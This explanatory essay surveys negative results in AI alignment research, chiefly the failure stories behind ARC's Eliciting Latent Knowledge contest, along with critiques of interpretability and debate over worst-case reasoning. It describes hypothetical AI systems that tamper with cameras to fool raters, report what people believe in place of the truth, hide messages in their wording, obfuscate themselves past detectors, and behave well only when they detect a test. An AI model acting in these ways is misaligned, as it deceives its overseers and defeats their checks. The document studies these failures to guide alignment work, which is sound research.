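# Negative Results and Discarded Approaches as Progress in AI Alignment

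## What is a negative result in alignment research, and why might it count as progress?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. This is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until a system's outputs score well on some measure, but it can score well for reasons they never wanted. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is left. In early 2026 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had just quit his AI safety job, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that he thought current strategies would be enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in the same article that the field was still working "on easy mode", because its models were not yet really superhuman.

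A negative result in alignment research is a finding that a method, proof strategy or research approach does not do what its proponents hoped. An approach is a broad idea, and methods are specific procedures that put versions of it into practice. Much of what the field has learned so far consists of negative results, and serious researchers disagree about whether accumulating them counts as progress.

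### Some technical vocabulary

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before producing an output. The activations at each layer form a list with thousands of entries, which researchers treat as a vector x. If the network has detected that a statement is false, or that a user means harm, that information is probably somewhere in x, but it isn't labeled.

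A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading it. Researchers collect inputs whose answers they already know, such as true and false statements, record x for each, and fit one weight per entry of x. The probe then computes w·x + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and classifies the input as "true" if the total is above zero. Neel Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called probes a simple, boring technique that works.

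Because probes take so little work to train, they often serve as a baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to show that it adds anything. A new detector that catches 90% of harmful requests fails this test if a probe trained in an afternoon catches 95%.

To train a system on human feedback, developers have people rate or compare its outputs, fit a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the system so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. This rewards outputs for looking good to raters, which is the same as being good only as long as raters can tell the difference.

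Data are in distribution when they resemble the training data, and out of distribution when they differ in kind. Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) includes an example from medical imaging. A classifier trained to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays of patients already under treatment may instead learn to spot the chest drain, which is easier to see than the collapse. It does well on similar X-rays but can miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, who has no drain.

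### Five kinds of negative result

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a negative result narrowly, as one where an experiment fails to reject the usual null hypothesis. Roughly, this means the data give no good reason to think the method makes a difference. Alignment research needs a broader definition because some of its failures involve no experiment.

The kind of negative result that takes the least work is a counterexample on paper, which describes a situation where a method would fail. The theorist Paul Christiano gives one against human feedback in *My research methodology* (2021). In his example, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan and picks the plan whose predicted footage people would rate highest. It may find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever actually happens.

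An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method in a defined class can meet a defined goal under stated assumptions. A standard example is the Abel–Ruffini theorem in algebra, which shows that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. The limits of the class matter, because numerical methods can solve those same equations to any desired accuracy.

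Another kind of negative result is a method performing worse than a baseline. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Results like this are informative only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the effect, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out about null results.

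A defense's failure is more awkward when the defense has already passed a test. For example, a filter might block every known trick for extracting dangerous instructions from a chatbot, then fail when somebody designs new tricks to get past it. Explanations can also fail on retesting. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe researchers who found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated a single neuron of BERT, an early language model, but did not find it in a different dataset.

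Finally, researchers sometimes abandon their own approach. In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a largely unpublished program to find foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the team had executed it badly, the domain was simply hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

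### The case for counting failures as progress

Christiano gives the most explicit account of how a failure can move research forward. He alternates between proposing a training method and telling a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he can tell even one such story.

In the camera story, human feedback fails because the AI's predictive model contains information that the raters lack. The next family of methods therefore gives the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences a person would miss. Christiano then described a way that whole family could fail. The AI might find its model of the world through a search far too large to split into pieces that an assistant could handle. That model would cover events off camera, such as what code some computer is running, and the assistants would have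 no way to access that information.

His next candidate, imitative generalization, searches only among models of the world that a person can understand with help. In the story against it, the AI models the world atom by atom. Adding statements about what people care about makes such a model more complicated without improving its predictions, so nothing in the search favors keeping them. This story contained a mistake, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano noticed the mistake, rewrote the story around a model that is merely lower-level or stranger than human concepts, and concluded that the difficulty remained.

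After three rounds Christiano had no working method, but he had a fairly precise description of an obstacle. It was close to what researchers went on to study as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even where its trainers cannot check. Anyone proposing a fourth method now knows that it has to handle this obstacle. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If every proposal failed, he would try to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counted as a second "victory condition".

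Such an account would matter well outside research. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that if there were clear evidence that alignment is close to impossible, the only rational course would be an enforced pause in AI development.

Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, uses historical examples to defend failure in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He would not have bet on any current alignment proposal, but he thought the field was making progress. He notes that Copernicus's sun-centered system did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. Computational complexity theory has made more progress by asking why some problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Shimi expected researchers to redirect or abandon many of the programs he listed, but he still wanted more work on them because he thought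 parts of them would survive.

Failures also free researchers to work on something else. Nanda's team spent 2025 moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and to design new ones only once baselines have failed. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on models' awareness of being tested, in which simply steering the activations did better than more complex techniques.

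A failure can also remove unjustified confidence. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, and they can look very convincing. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount that when researchers set layers of the network to random values, the maps barely changed, so they were not showing what the network had learned. Anyone who had approved a classifier because of such a map had false assurance, meaning confidence based on a test that an unsafe system could pass. Losing false assurance produces no new method, but it seems the hardest benefit of negative results to dispute.

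### The case against

Elimination can identify the right candidate when the list is short and contains it, as with a detective's suspects. It isn't obvious that either condition holds in alignment. Suppose researchers have five candidate methods, believe that at most one works, and put the chance that one does at 50%, spread evenly, so each starts at 10%. When one fails, the other four rise to about 11% each, while the chance that anything on the list works falls to about 44%. If the list instead has a hundred candidates, one failure raises each remaining candidate from 0.5% to only 0.5025% and lowers the total to about 49.7%. Researchers then learn almost nothing about where to look and have slightly less reason to think that anything on the list works.

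MIRI's failure seems to have removed only one approach from a long list. Its leaders lost hope in their own approach and stayed just as pessimistic about everyone else's. Soares could not say what had gone wrong, so outsiders did not learn of an obstacle to design around either. Christiano's stories are more useful to the extent that each one rules out a whole family of methods. The value of a negative result therefore depends a good deal on how many other methods would fail for the same reason.

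Soares objects instead to the problems researchers choose. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training while its good behavior does not. His 2022 essay reviews more than a dozen research programs and concludes that most of the field is not working on this problem. He forecast "death by problem not assailed". If he is right, neither failure nor success in most of these programs would reveal much about the central problem. His argument depends heavily on the sharp left turn, which other researchers doubt, and he warns that his imaginary dialogues may misrepresent the people in them. He does not object to failure itself, and a hundred mostly unrelated attempts on the hard problem would make him more optimistic even if he expected each one to fail.

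Hendrycks and Hiscott base their case on the record of one approach, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks down to their neurons and circuits. Besides the saliency maps and the BERT neuron, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The article describes the returns from more than a decade of research on mechanistic interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Hendrycks is not neutral, because he works on representation engineering, a rival approach that the article recommends instead. In recommending it, the article uses the failures to guide where effort should go, which is one of the benefits the other side claims for negative results.

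A commenter on Shimi's essay pointed out a problem with his historical examples too. The commenter bet that many ideas that first looked like garbage were garbage, and added that alignment needs a solution to one particular problem, whereas the celebrated false starts of science only had to lead somewhere useful. A related exchange followed Richard Ngo's *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022), which argued that hard scientific problems usually require compelling insights. If so, a large number of near misses might contain nothing of value. Shimi answered that great insights tend to grow out of incorrect ideas that serve as scaffolding and are later discarded. Ngo liked the pushback, but he still wanted researchers to say plainly whether they had an insight or merely the best direction they could think of. Eric Drexler, another participant, rejected Ngo's premise. He argued that alignment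 is engineering and that engineers reached space by improving and combining many components, with no single special insight, which would make failed components an ordinary part of the work.

Time also matters. MIRI dropped its program partly because it was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline. Garriga-Alonso takes the opposite view, arguing in Transformer that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, still be fine, and learn from their mistakes. That holds only while the failures are visible and survivable, and Leike's remark about easy mode is a reason to doubt that they always will be.

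The effort needed to try a method is changing too. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from AI systems that devise and test alignment methods themselves. Across ten known alignment failures, the systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to work, and giving the systems human ideas to start from did not improve performance. If AI systems can work through methods like this, ruling out one more is worth less than it used to be. An explanation of why a whole class of methods fails should keep more of its value, especially for problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, unlike those ten.

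### Three tests for the cases

These arguments are too general to settle any particular case. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), which covers a neighboring field, proposes judging a negative result partly by whether others can reproduce it and whether it changes understanding or later research decisions. For alignment, that suggests asking whether the result changed what people did next, whether the reason for the failure also applied to other methods, and whether the result held up when somebody checked it.

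A negative result can change what people do, transfer to other work, or hold up under scrutiny without doing all three. MIRI's abandoned program clearly changed what people did: some staff left, others switched projects, and a few stayed to attempt a rescue. Its lesson transferred poorly because nobody could name the cause of the failure. The saliency-map result transfers well, since anyone can randomize a network's weights and see whether another kind of explanation changes. Christiano's story about atoms did not hold up as he first told it, but he judged that it did after he repaired it. Whether a result changed what people did is the easiest of the three to determine, but also the most likely to mislead, because a field can change direction in response to a result that turns out to be wrong.

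## What did the counterexamples to ELK proposals teach?

The obstacle that stopped Christiano's early methods soon became a research problem of its own. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on alignment theory. They also went through the fixes they had already tried and found to fail. ARC then offered prizes for better fixes. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) covers 197 proposals and gives a counterexample for each main family of proposals.

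### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

The setting is a more detailed version of Christiano's camera story. An imaginary building called the SmartVault guards a diamond, and an AI operates its many actuators. As before, the AI chooses plans by how people would rate the predicted footage. A neural network called the predictor takes the first part of a video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. Some sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters can judge them only by the predicted video.

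Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief cover the camera lens with a screen that shows the diamond on its pedestal, then steal the real diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond, but it could hardly have done so without representing the screen somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a second output, the reporter, which reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for the raters to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the trick worked.

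The reporter is hard to train because people can supply answers only for clips they understand. The obvious procedure is to train it on clips of a weak AI running the vault, whose tampering anybody can spot, and hope that good answers on these easy clips carry over to hard ones. At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the activations that represent the diamond and puts their content into human terms. The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

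In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 clips, the diamond stays put in 700, a thief plainly takes it in 250, and in the other 50 the weak AI blocks the camera so clumsily that the raters notice. The raters label every clip correctly. The direct translator matches every label because it reports what happened, and the human simulator does too because it reports what people believe, which is correct for these clips. Training adjusts a network only to reduce its errors, so it would leave both reporters unchanged. But they disagree about the thief with the screen, where the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

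Mistakes by the raters make the problem worse. If they mislabel 10 clips, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator drops to 990. Asking the system whether it is being honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a conversation in which someone asks this of a model that computes what its questioner is most likely to believe, and the model answers yes.

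### The builder and the breaker

ARC turned Christiano's habit of alternating between proposals and failure stories into a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is one way the predictor and the human raters might work internally. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and try to show that the story contradicts itself or that training would have produced the good reporter. The breaker needs a new story if the builder succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

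Most of the test cases use Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The breaker gives the predictor a huge net and the humans a smaller one with different variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each position (x, y, z) that records what is there, while the humans have a single variable for where the diamond is. Direct translation would mean searching the positions for the diamond and checking whether its coordinates lie inside the vault.

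Nobody at ARC expected a real network to be a tidy Bayes net, but the builder can't dismiss that case as unlikely, because ARC held proposals to a worst-case standard, which is itself controversial. The breaker must show a model giving an unambiguously wrong answer about something concrete, even though the model can interpret the question and has the information to answer it correctly. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event did not occur.

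The first repairs tried to improve the data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who were watching, and then label the clip. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks only a few others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer makes errors in training that the direct translator doesn't. The breaker then switches to a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter gets every training clip right but fails once the AI exploits some effect in transistors that no human knows about.

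AI assistants and imitative generalization, the methods from Christiano's earlier rounds, extend what people can understand. The breaker replied that gradient descent may learn about the world with less compute than any process of explaining it to people, so for a fixed amount of compute the predictor would still understand more than they do. These rounds affected what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set the contest rules, ARC said it suspected that better data could not solve ELK and that a solution would have to depend on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers.

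### Why a large predictor defeats most penalties

To favor one internal structure over another, a developer can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = error on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have zero error, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower loss. The task is to find a penalty that the human simulator can't avoid.

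Penalizing complexity can fail to select the direct translator when the predictor has many variables. The penalty seems promising because the human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the human simulator's size, S, depends only on the human model, while the dictionary's size, T(N), can grow with the number N of variables in the predictor. If the predictor models the world in low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room, every layer in between (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) makes the dictionary longer. Once T(N) exceeds S, the penalty selects the human simulator.

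A penalty on computing time has the same problem. With 10¹³ variables, a direct translator might have to consult a great many of them to answer almost any question. Christiano and colleagues were less confident of this counterexample, though, because a direct translator could reuse a lot of work the predictor has already done, and somebody might devise questions hard enough to slow a human simulator down.

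The comparison between S and T(N) also explains most of what happened in the contest. Suppose a new penalty catches the plain human simulator, but a modified version that adds k to S would get past it. If k depends on the human model and not on N, then S + k is still less than T(N) for a large enough predictor, so a builder whose penalty only adds k to S will lose.

### Five ideas from the contest

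One popular proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Suppose two worlds produce identical footage, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, since it depends only on the footage, while the direct translator's answers differ. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's activations as a random seed to pick one of the many worlds a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary a great deal but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

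Because random answers ought to be useless, some proposals instead reward the reporter when a second AI can use its answers to do a task well, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations. This fails because the reporter can hide information in its choice of wording, which is called steganography. If each answer has two phrasings with the same meaning, twenty answers can convey any of about a million messages, whether or not the answers are true.

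Entrants patched the problem, for example by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then needed a more elaborate counterexample, in which the reporter encodes its message in facts that the footage leaves open, such as events on the dark side of the moon. An entrant could exclude irrelevant questions about the moon, but it is harder to exclude questions about tampering, where the footage also leaves many details open and the truth matters most. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this encoding with a realistic amount of computation, but assumed a world in which it could.

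Another proposal relied on continuity, penalizing a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises the fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, halving the time with each attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and falls entirely between two camera frames. The direct translator's answers barely change between attempts nine and ten, but the human simulator's switch from a theft to a safe diamond, so the penalty should catch it. The penalty requires a definition of a small change in the world, and the natural one is a small change in the predictor's activations. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the list but completely change the facts, so honest answers would also change suddenly and be penalized.

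Several entrants wanted to penalize reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations. They reasoned that a human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, so an honest reporter should need fewer activations. ARC replied with a story from the 2021 report. A thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, its activations determine what people will believe, but not yet whether the thief steals the diamond. A human simulator can stop there, so it reads fewer activations than an honest reporter. Fixing in advance which activations the reporter may read doesn't help either, because the predictor may store a fact in a different place each time.

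The last of the five was to detect the human simulator directly. The simulator must contain something like a model of a person, so another network might be able to predict human behavior from its activations, and training could penalize any reporter for which this works. The breaker's counterexample was obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its outputs stay the same but nobody can tell from the code how it produces them. ARC noted that cryptographers considered a very strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, plausible, and that much weaker obfuscation would defeat the concrete proposals. An obfuscated human simulator is bigger than a plain one, but for a large enough predictor it is still smaller than the direct translator.

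Not all counterexamples were this easy for the breaker. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could answer questions but not reveal what a person would see, and ARC admitted that it didn't know whether the bad reporter in its reply was computationally feasible. Others proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Honest translation might be easiest for the first predictor, and each later step would need only a small update. ARC pointed out that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second, very different way of making predictions. An honest reporter then has to learn a whole new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier. The resulting reporter would be honest about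 only part of the predictor's knowledge.

The ELK counterexamples are more useful than their number suggests because many of them depend on the same premise, that human simulation is easier than translation. Proposals as different as seeking varied answers, detecting human simulation, hiding parts of the input and selecting reporters that agree with each other can all fail for this reason. A researcher with a new penalty can check it against that premise in an afternoon. The drawback is that the premise may not hold. Christiano and colleagues allowed that language models might think mostly in concepts that people share, in which case translation could stay easy and many of these counterexamples would have little relevance to real systems.

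### What earned money

Entrants could win ARC's ELK prize without solving ELK. ARC listed the features that the breaker had already used, such as a predictor much larger than the human model, and paid for any proposal that could only fail if the breaker added something new. Proposals to reward varied answers or detect human simulation got honorable mentions at most, because the listed features were enough to break them. Proposals to help a second AI won prizes if they dealt with the simple wording trick and forced ARC to assume the harder version. Penalizing the number of activations was a borderline case because the counterexample was technically new but had the same structure as an old one. Most entries of that kind won because of their other ingredients.

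The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that was especially promising or took a new idea to break, but nobody received that much. Sam Marks received $20,000 for his continuity proposal, the largest award in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covered 30 proposals from 25 people.

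ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries and said that several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. It also said that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. About 90% of the entries fell into the main families of proposals.

Ruling out candidates helps more when there are few of them. The convergence of 197 attempts on the same handful of ideas could mean that there are few to find, but the entrants were far from independent. ARC had asked them to read the 2021 report, which already described a series of penalties and their weaknesses, and the proposals about activations extended one of those penalties. People who start from the same document tend to have similar ideas, so the convergence is decent evidence about what a reader of that report would think of next, but much weaker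 evidence about what could work.

The verdicts were also quick, and a counterexample on paper takes so little time that it can easily refute something slightly different from what the author meant. ARC acknowledged many fuzzy judgment calls and somewhat different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. In the comments on the results, one entrant argued that ARC's counterexamples did not apply to their proposal. It reversed the usual direction by training a model to generate the predictor's activations from a question and an answer, then choosing the answer that made the real activations most probable. ARC conceded that it had misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it, then offered a counterexample to the version it had understood. This counterexample again relied on a human model that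 needs much less computation than translation. The entrant responded with a more precise version of the proposal.

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's results, Mark Xu wrote that after about nine months of work, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by some "simple trick" but had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three. According to the 2021 report, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution was possible, but these are rough guesses by two different people, so the difference doesn't show that the contest made ARC more pessimistic. Xu's answer does suggest that the result was limited, since ARC had a long list of failures with a common cause but no argument that every method must fail for the same reason.

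### What ARC did next

ARC's later work seems aimed more at understanding networks well enough to calculate what they will do than at finding the right penalty. The posts listed on GreaterWrong's *Alignment Research Center* page include prizes for matrix completion problems in May 2023, and work on tail risk and low-probability outputs in the autumn of 2024. The low-probability work aimed to estimate how often a model would do something too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. In a talk on it, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported that methods using a model's internals could beat naive sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the team reoriented in 2025 around one concrete goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs.

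Sampling means running the model on many inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. That assumption is dangerous for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's view, explains the alternative with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which sum to 40. The sampling estimate divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. ARC's alternative starts from a reasoned guess that the values balance out and that knowing one number's value doesn't help predict another's. It therefore treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero and divides 40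 by 2³⁰, about a billion, which gives an estimate very close to zero.

ARC calls this kind of estimate mechanistic. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling. It uses the weights to track statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on sample inputs. However, networks with random weights are much easier to analyze than trained ones, because training creates structure that a simple estimator would miss.

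To deal with that structure, ARC wants to watch a model as it trains, record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and feed the record to the estimator. Developers would then estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic, and train it to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch the training, and not just inspect the finished model, because of obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, and if it could be used to scramble a finished model's weights, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

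ARC used this same cryptographic idea against contest entries in 2022, although it played a different role. In the contest, the scrambled object was a reporter, and the scrambling got it past one particular penalty. In 2026 the concern extends to the whole model, and ARC treats it as a constraint that its own plan has to satisfy. The 2026 account cites the general belief among cryptographers and never mentions the contest, so the record shows only that ARC took the same difficulty seriously both times, not that the counterexample led to the plan. It is also unclear whether the plan would defeat the old counterexample. Watching the training should help if a human simulator is readable before it becomes scrambled, but if gradient descent built it scrambled from the beginning, the record of training might be just as hard to read.

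ARC now treats the hacked camera problem as part of mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers hope that understanding why a model usually gets good results will let them tell when it gets one for the wrong reason, such as when footage looks fine because somebody tampered with the lens. According to ARC's 2026 account, nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The account lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models succeed at all.

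Christiano gave much the same order of priorities in *Returning to ARC*, his August 2026 announcement that he was coming back as its executive director. He still believes that explanations would let developers define a model's goals in terms of the causes of what people observe. ARC has spent little time on that recently because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck. He thinks explanations very probably exist for everything a network does, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

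## Should a worst-case counterexample rule out a method that works in practice?

In the ELK contest, ARC rejected proposals because they could fail in situations it did not expect to meet, such as a predictor that is a single tidy Bayes net. The rule it applied comes from Christiano's *My research methodology*. He rejects a training algorithm if there is one plausible story in which the AI turns against people, even if that story is very unlikely. He also rejects it if its users would end up with AI too weak or too expensive to compete. Most engineers would find it odd to reject a tool over an unlikely failure, since nearly every tool they rely on fails on some input.

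### Why Christiano thinks one story is enough

Most techniques for preventing this kind of misalignment depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what much larger networks will learn and how they will generalize. Christiano wants an algorithm that works however those facts turn out. He admits this is a much higher bar, but he thinks it makes the research easier in some ways. Inventing a failure is usually faster than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, so a researcher can test many candidates. Very simple test cases become useful because the algorithm has to work on those too. And an algorithm that survives many kinds of imagined failure has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can test today. A comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one.

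A commenter on Christiano's post noted that the method is fast only at rejecting algorithms. One story about how an algorithm could fail is enough to reject it, but accepting it requires confidence that no such story exists. Christiano replied that researchers were still a long way from an algorithm for which failure stories were hard to find, so quick rejections would be useful for some time.

He says his estimate of a 25–50% chance of finding such an algorithm rests mostly on intuition. One intuition is that people usually either solve a theoretical problem or find a fairly clear reason why it can't be solved. This is also why he counts an explanation of why alignment might be impossible as a second way to succeed. Such an explanation could show which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that other researchers expected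 him to spend years without making progress, and that he should know by about the end of 2022 whether the work was succeeding. ARC was still looking for an algorithm in 2026, which fits the skeptics' forecast better than his.

### A counterexample that needed repair

A failure story can be wrong too, as Christiano's story against imitative generalization was at first. He described the method to Filan as a search for a reference manual that leads to good predictions without being too complicated. People take everything in the manual as true and use it to predict data, such as the next frame of a video. The hope is that the manual will contain information that would otherwise be hidden inside a neural network, so that its readers can tell when somebody has hacked a camera.

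Suppose the shortest manual that predicts the video is a million bits long. It describes the world atom by atom and explains how to read the video file off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. A more useful manual uses another 20,000 bits to explain which arrangements of atoms are people or diamonds. If each extra bit halves a manual's prior probability, the useful one starts out less probable by a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and it can never make up the difference because both manuals predict exactly the same pixels. The search therefore returns the shorter manual, which predicts the footage perfectly but doesn't show where the diamond is.

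The story was wrong because no computer can fully simulate a world that contains it, so a real model would have to take shortcuts. But those shortcuts could use terms that are lower-level than human concepts, or just alien, and the extra 20,000 bits would still bring no benefit. The repaired story holds up without atoms because the argument requires only a translation that makes the manual longer without improving its predictions.

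Another commenter asked why anyone would be fooled, since people would surely notice that the manual didn't let them predict the things they care about and would send the AI back to search again. This doesn't save the method by Christiano's criteria, because a manual that nobody can safely use leaves its owners uncompetitive. But a method that produces something people dare not use is much less alarming than one that tricks them, and labeling both simply "rejected" hides the difference.

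Some counterexamples took years to have an effect. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled an early objection to iterated amplification, a method that gives human raters AI assistants. The objection was that people who know only one language might be unable to supervise a translation. Christiano remembered discussing this in about 2016. In mid-2017 he still thought the approach might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. He explained that earlier he had not worked out exactly what a safe system would have to do. He couldn't tell how serious the example was until he knew which requirement it broke.

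### Three objections

Christiano's stories involve networks that simulate physics or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms, and he agrees that real networks won't be like that. Critics doubt that failures in such systems tell us much about real ones. He answers that a capable network will probably do some things that resemble deduction or physical modeling, and that he has seen no alignment method that works *because* a network is complicated. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have a desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. This reply is reasonable for methods that need every part to be safe, but as a general rule it has at least one exception, the simplex method described below.

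The word "plausible" has no fixed meaning either. Shah, who likes the methodology, wrote a story that fits any algorithm: its designers overlooked some circumstance, the network learned a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arose. If that story counts as plausible, the standard rejects every algorithm, so a rejection carries no information. Christiano said that he may start from a story like this but then has to specify what rule the network learned and why it leads to disaster in that circumstance. Some stories fail at this step. He stops once he has enough detail to believe that somebody could supply the rest, which he admits is a matter of judgment. Shah replied that he couldn't yet reproduce that judgment.

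Relying on a verdict that only one person can reach is a real weakness, because it is hard for anyone else to check. ARC reduced this problem for ELK by limiting the stories the breaker could tell. Christiano also points to early modern cryptography, where researchers began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned those stories into precise definitions. Alignment may follow the same path, but he concedes that a story about the world can never be as exact as the graphs on which theorists usually test algorithms.

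Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the standard rejects good methods. He was responding to Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), which defends the game that ARC used. Turner's example is a network trained first on ordinary data and then rewarded for approaching a diamond. The network might come to value diamonds or whatever produces the reward. When a breaker points to the second possibility, the builder abandons simple reward training. Turner would rather find out which training conditions lead to which outcome. He argued that researchers who keep assuming the worst about questions they could have tested end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

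Demski answered that the builder can run the test, and can also argue for probabilistic conclusions instead of worst-case ones. Turner accepted that his complaint was about how people usually play the game. They still disagreed about evidence, because Demski doubts that we can learn much about far more capable networks by testing today's. If he's right, Turner's experiments are less conclusive than they appear.

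The objection is also somewhat weaker because Christiano wanted theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and told Filan it was fairly plausible that a competent and careful team could get a good outcome with the best existing practices. When he rejects a method, he means that it doesn't solve the worst-case problem and that he will keep looking, not that developers should stop using it.

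### The simplex method

Computer scientists have had a similar argument about the simplex method, which has a long track record. George Dantzig proposed it in the 1940s for solving linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits that are also weighted sums, such as the hours available on each machine. The permitted solutions form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best solution, at least one is at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighboring corner is better.

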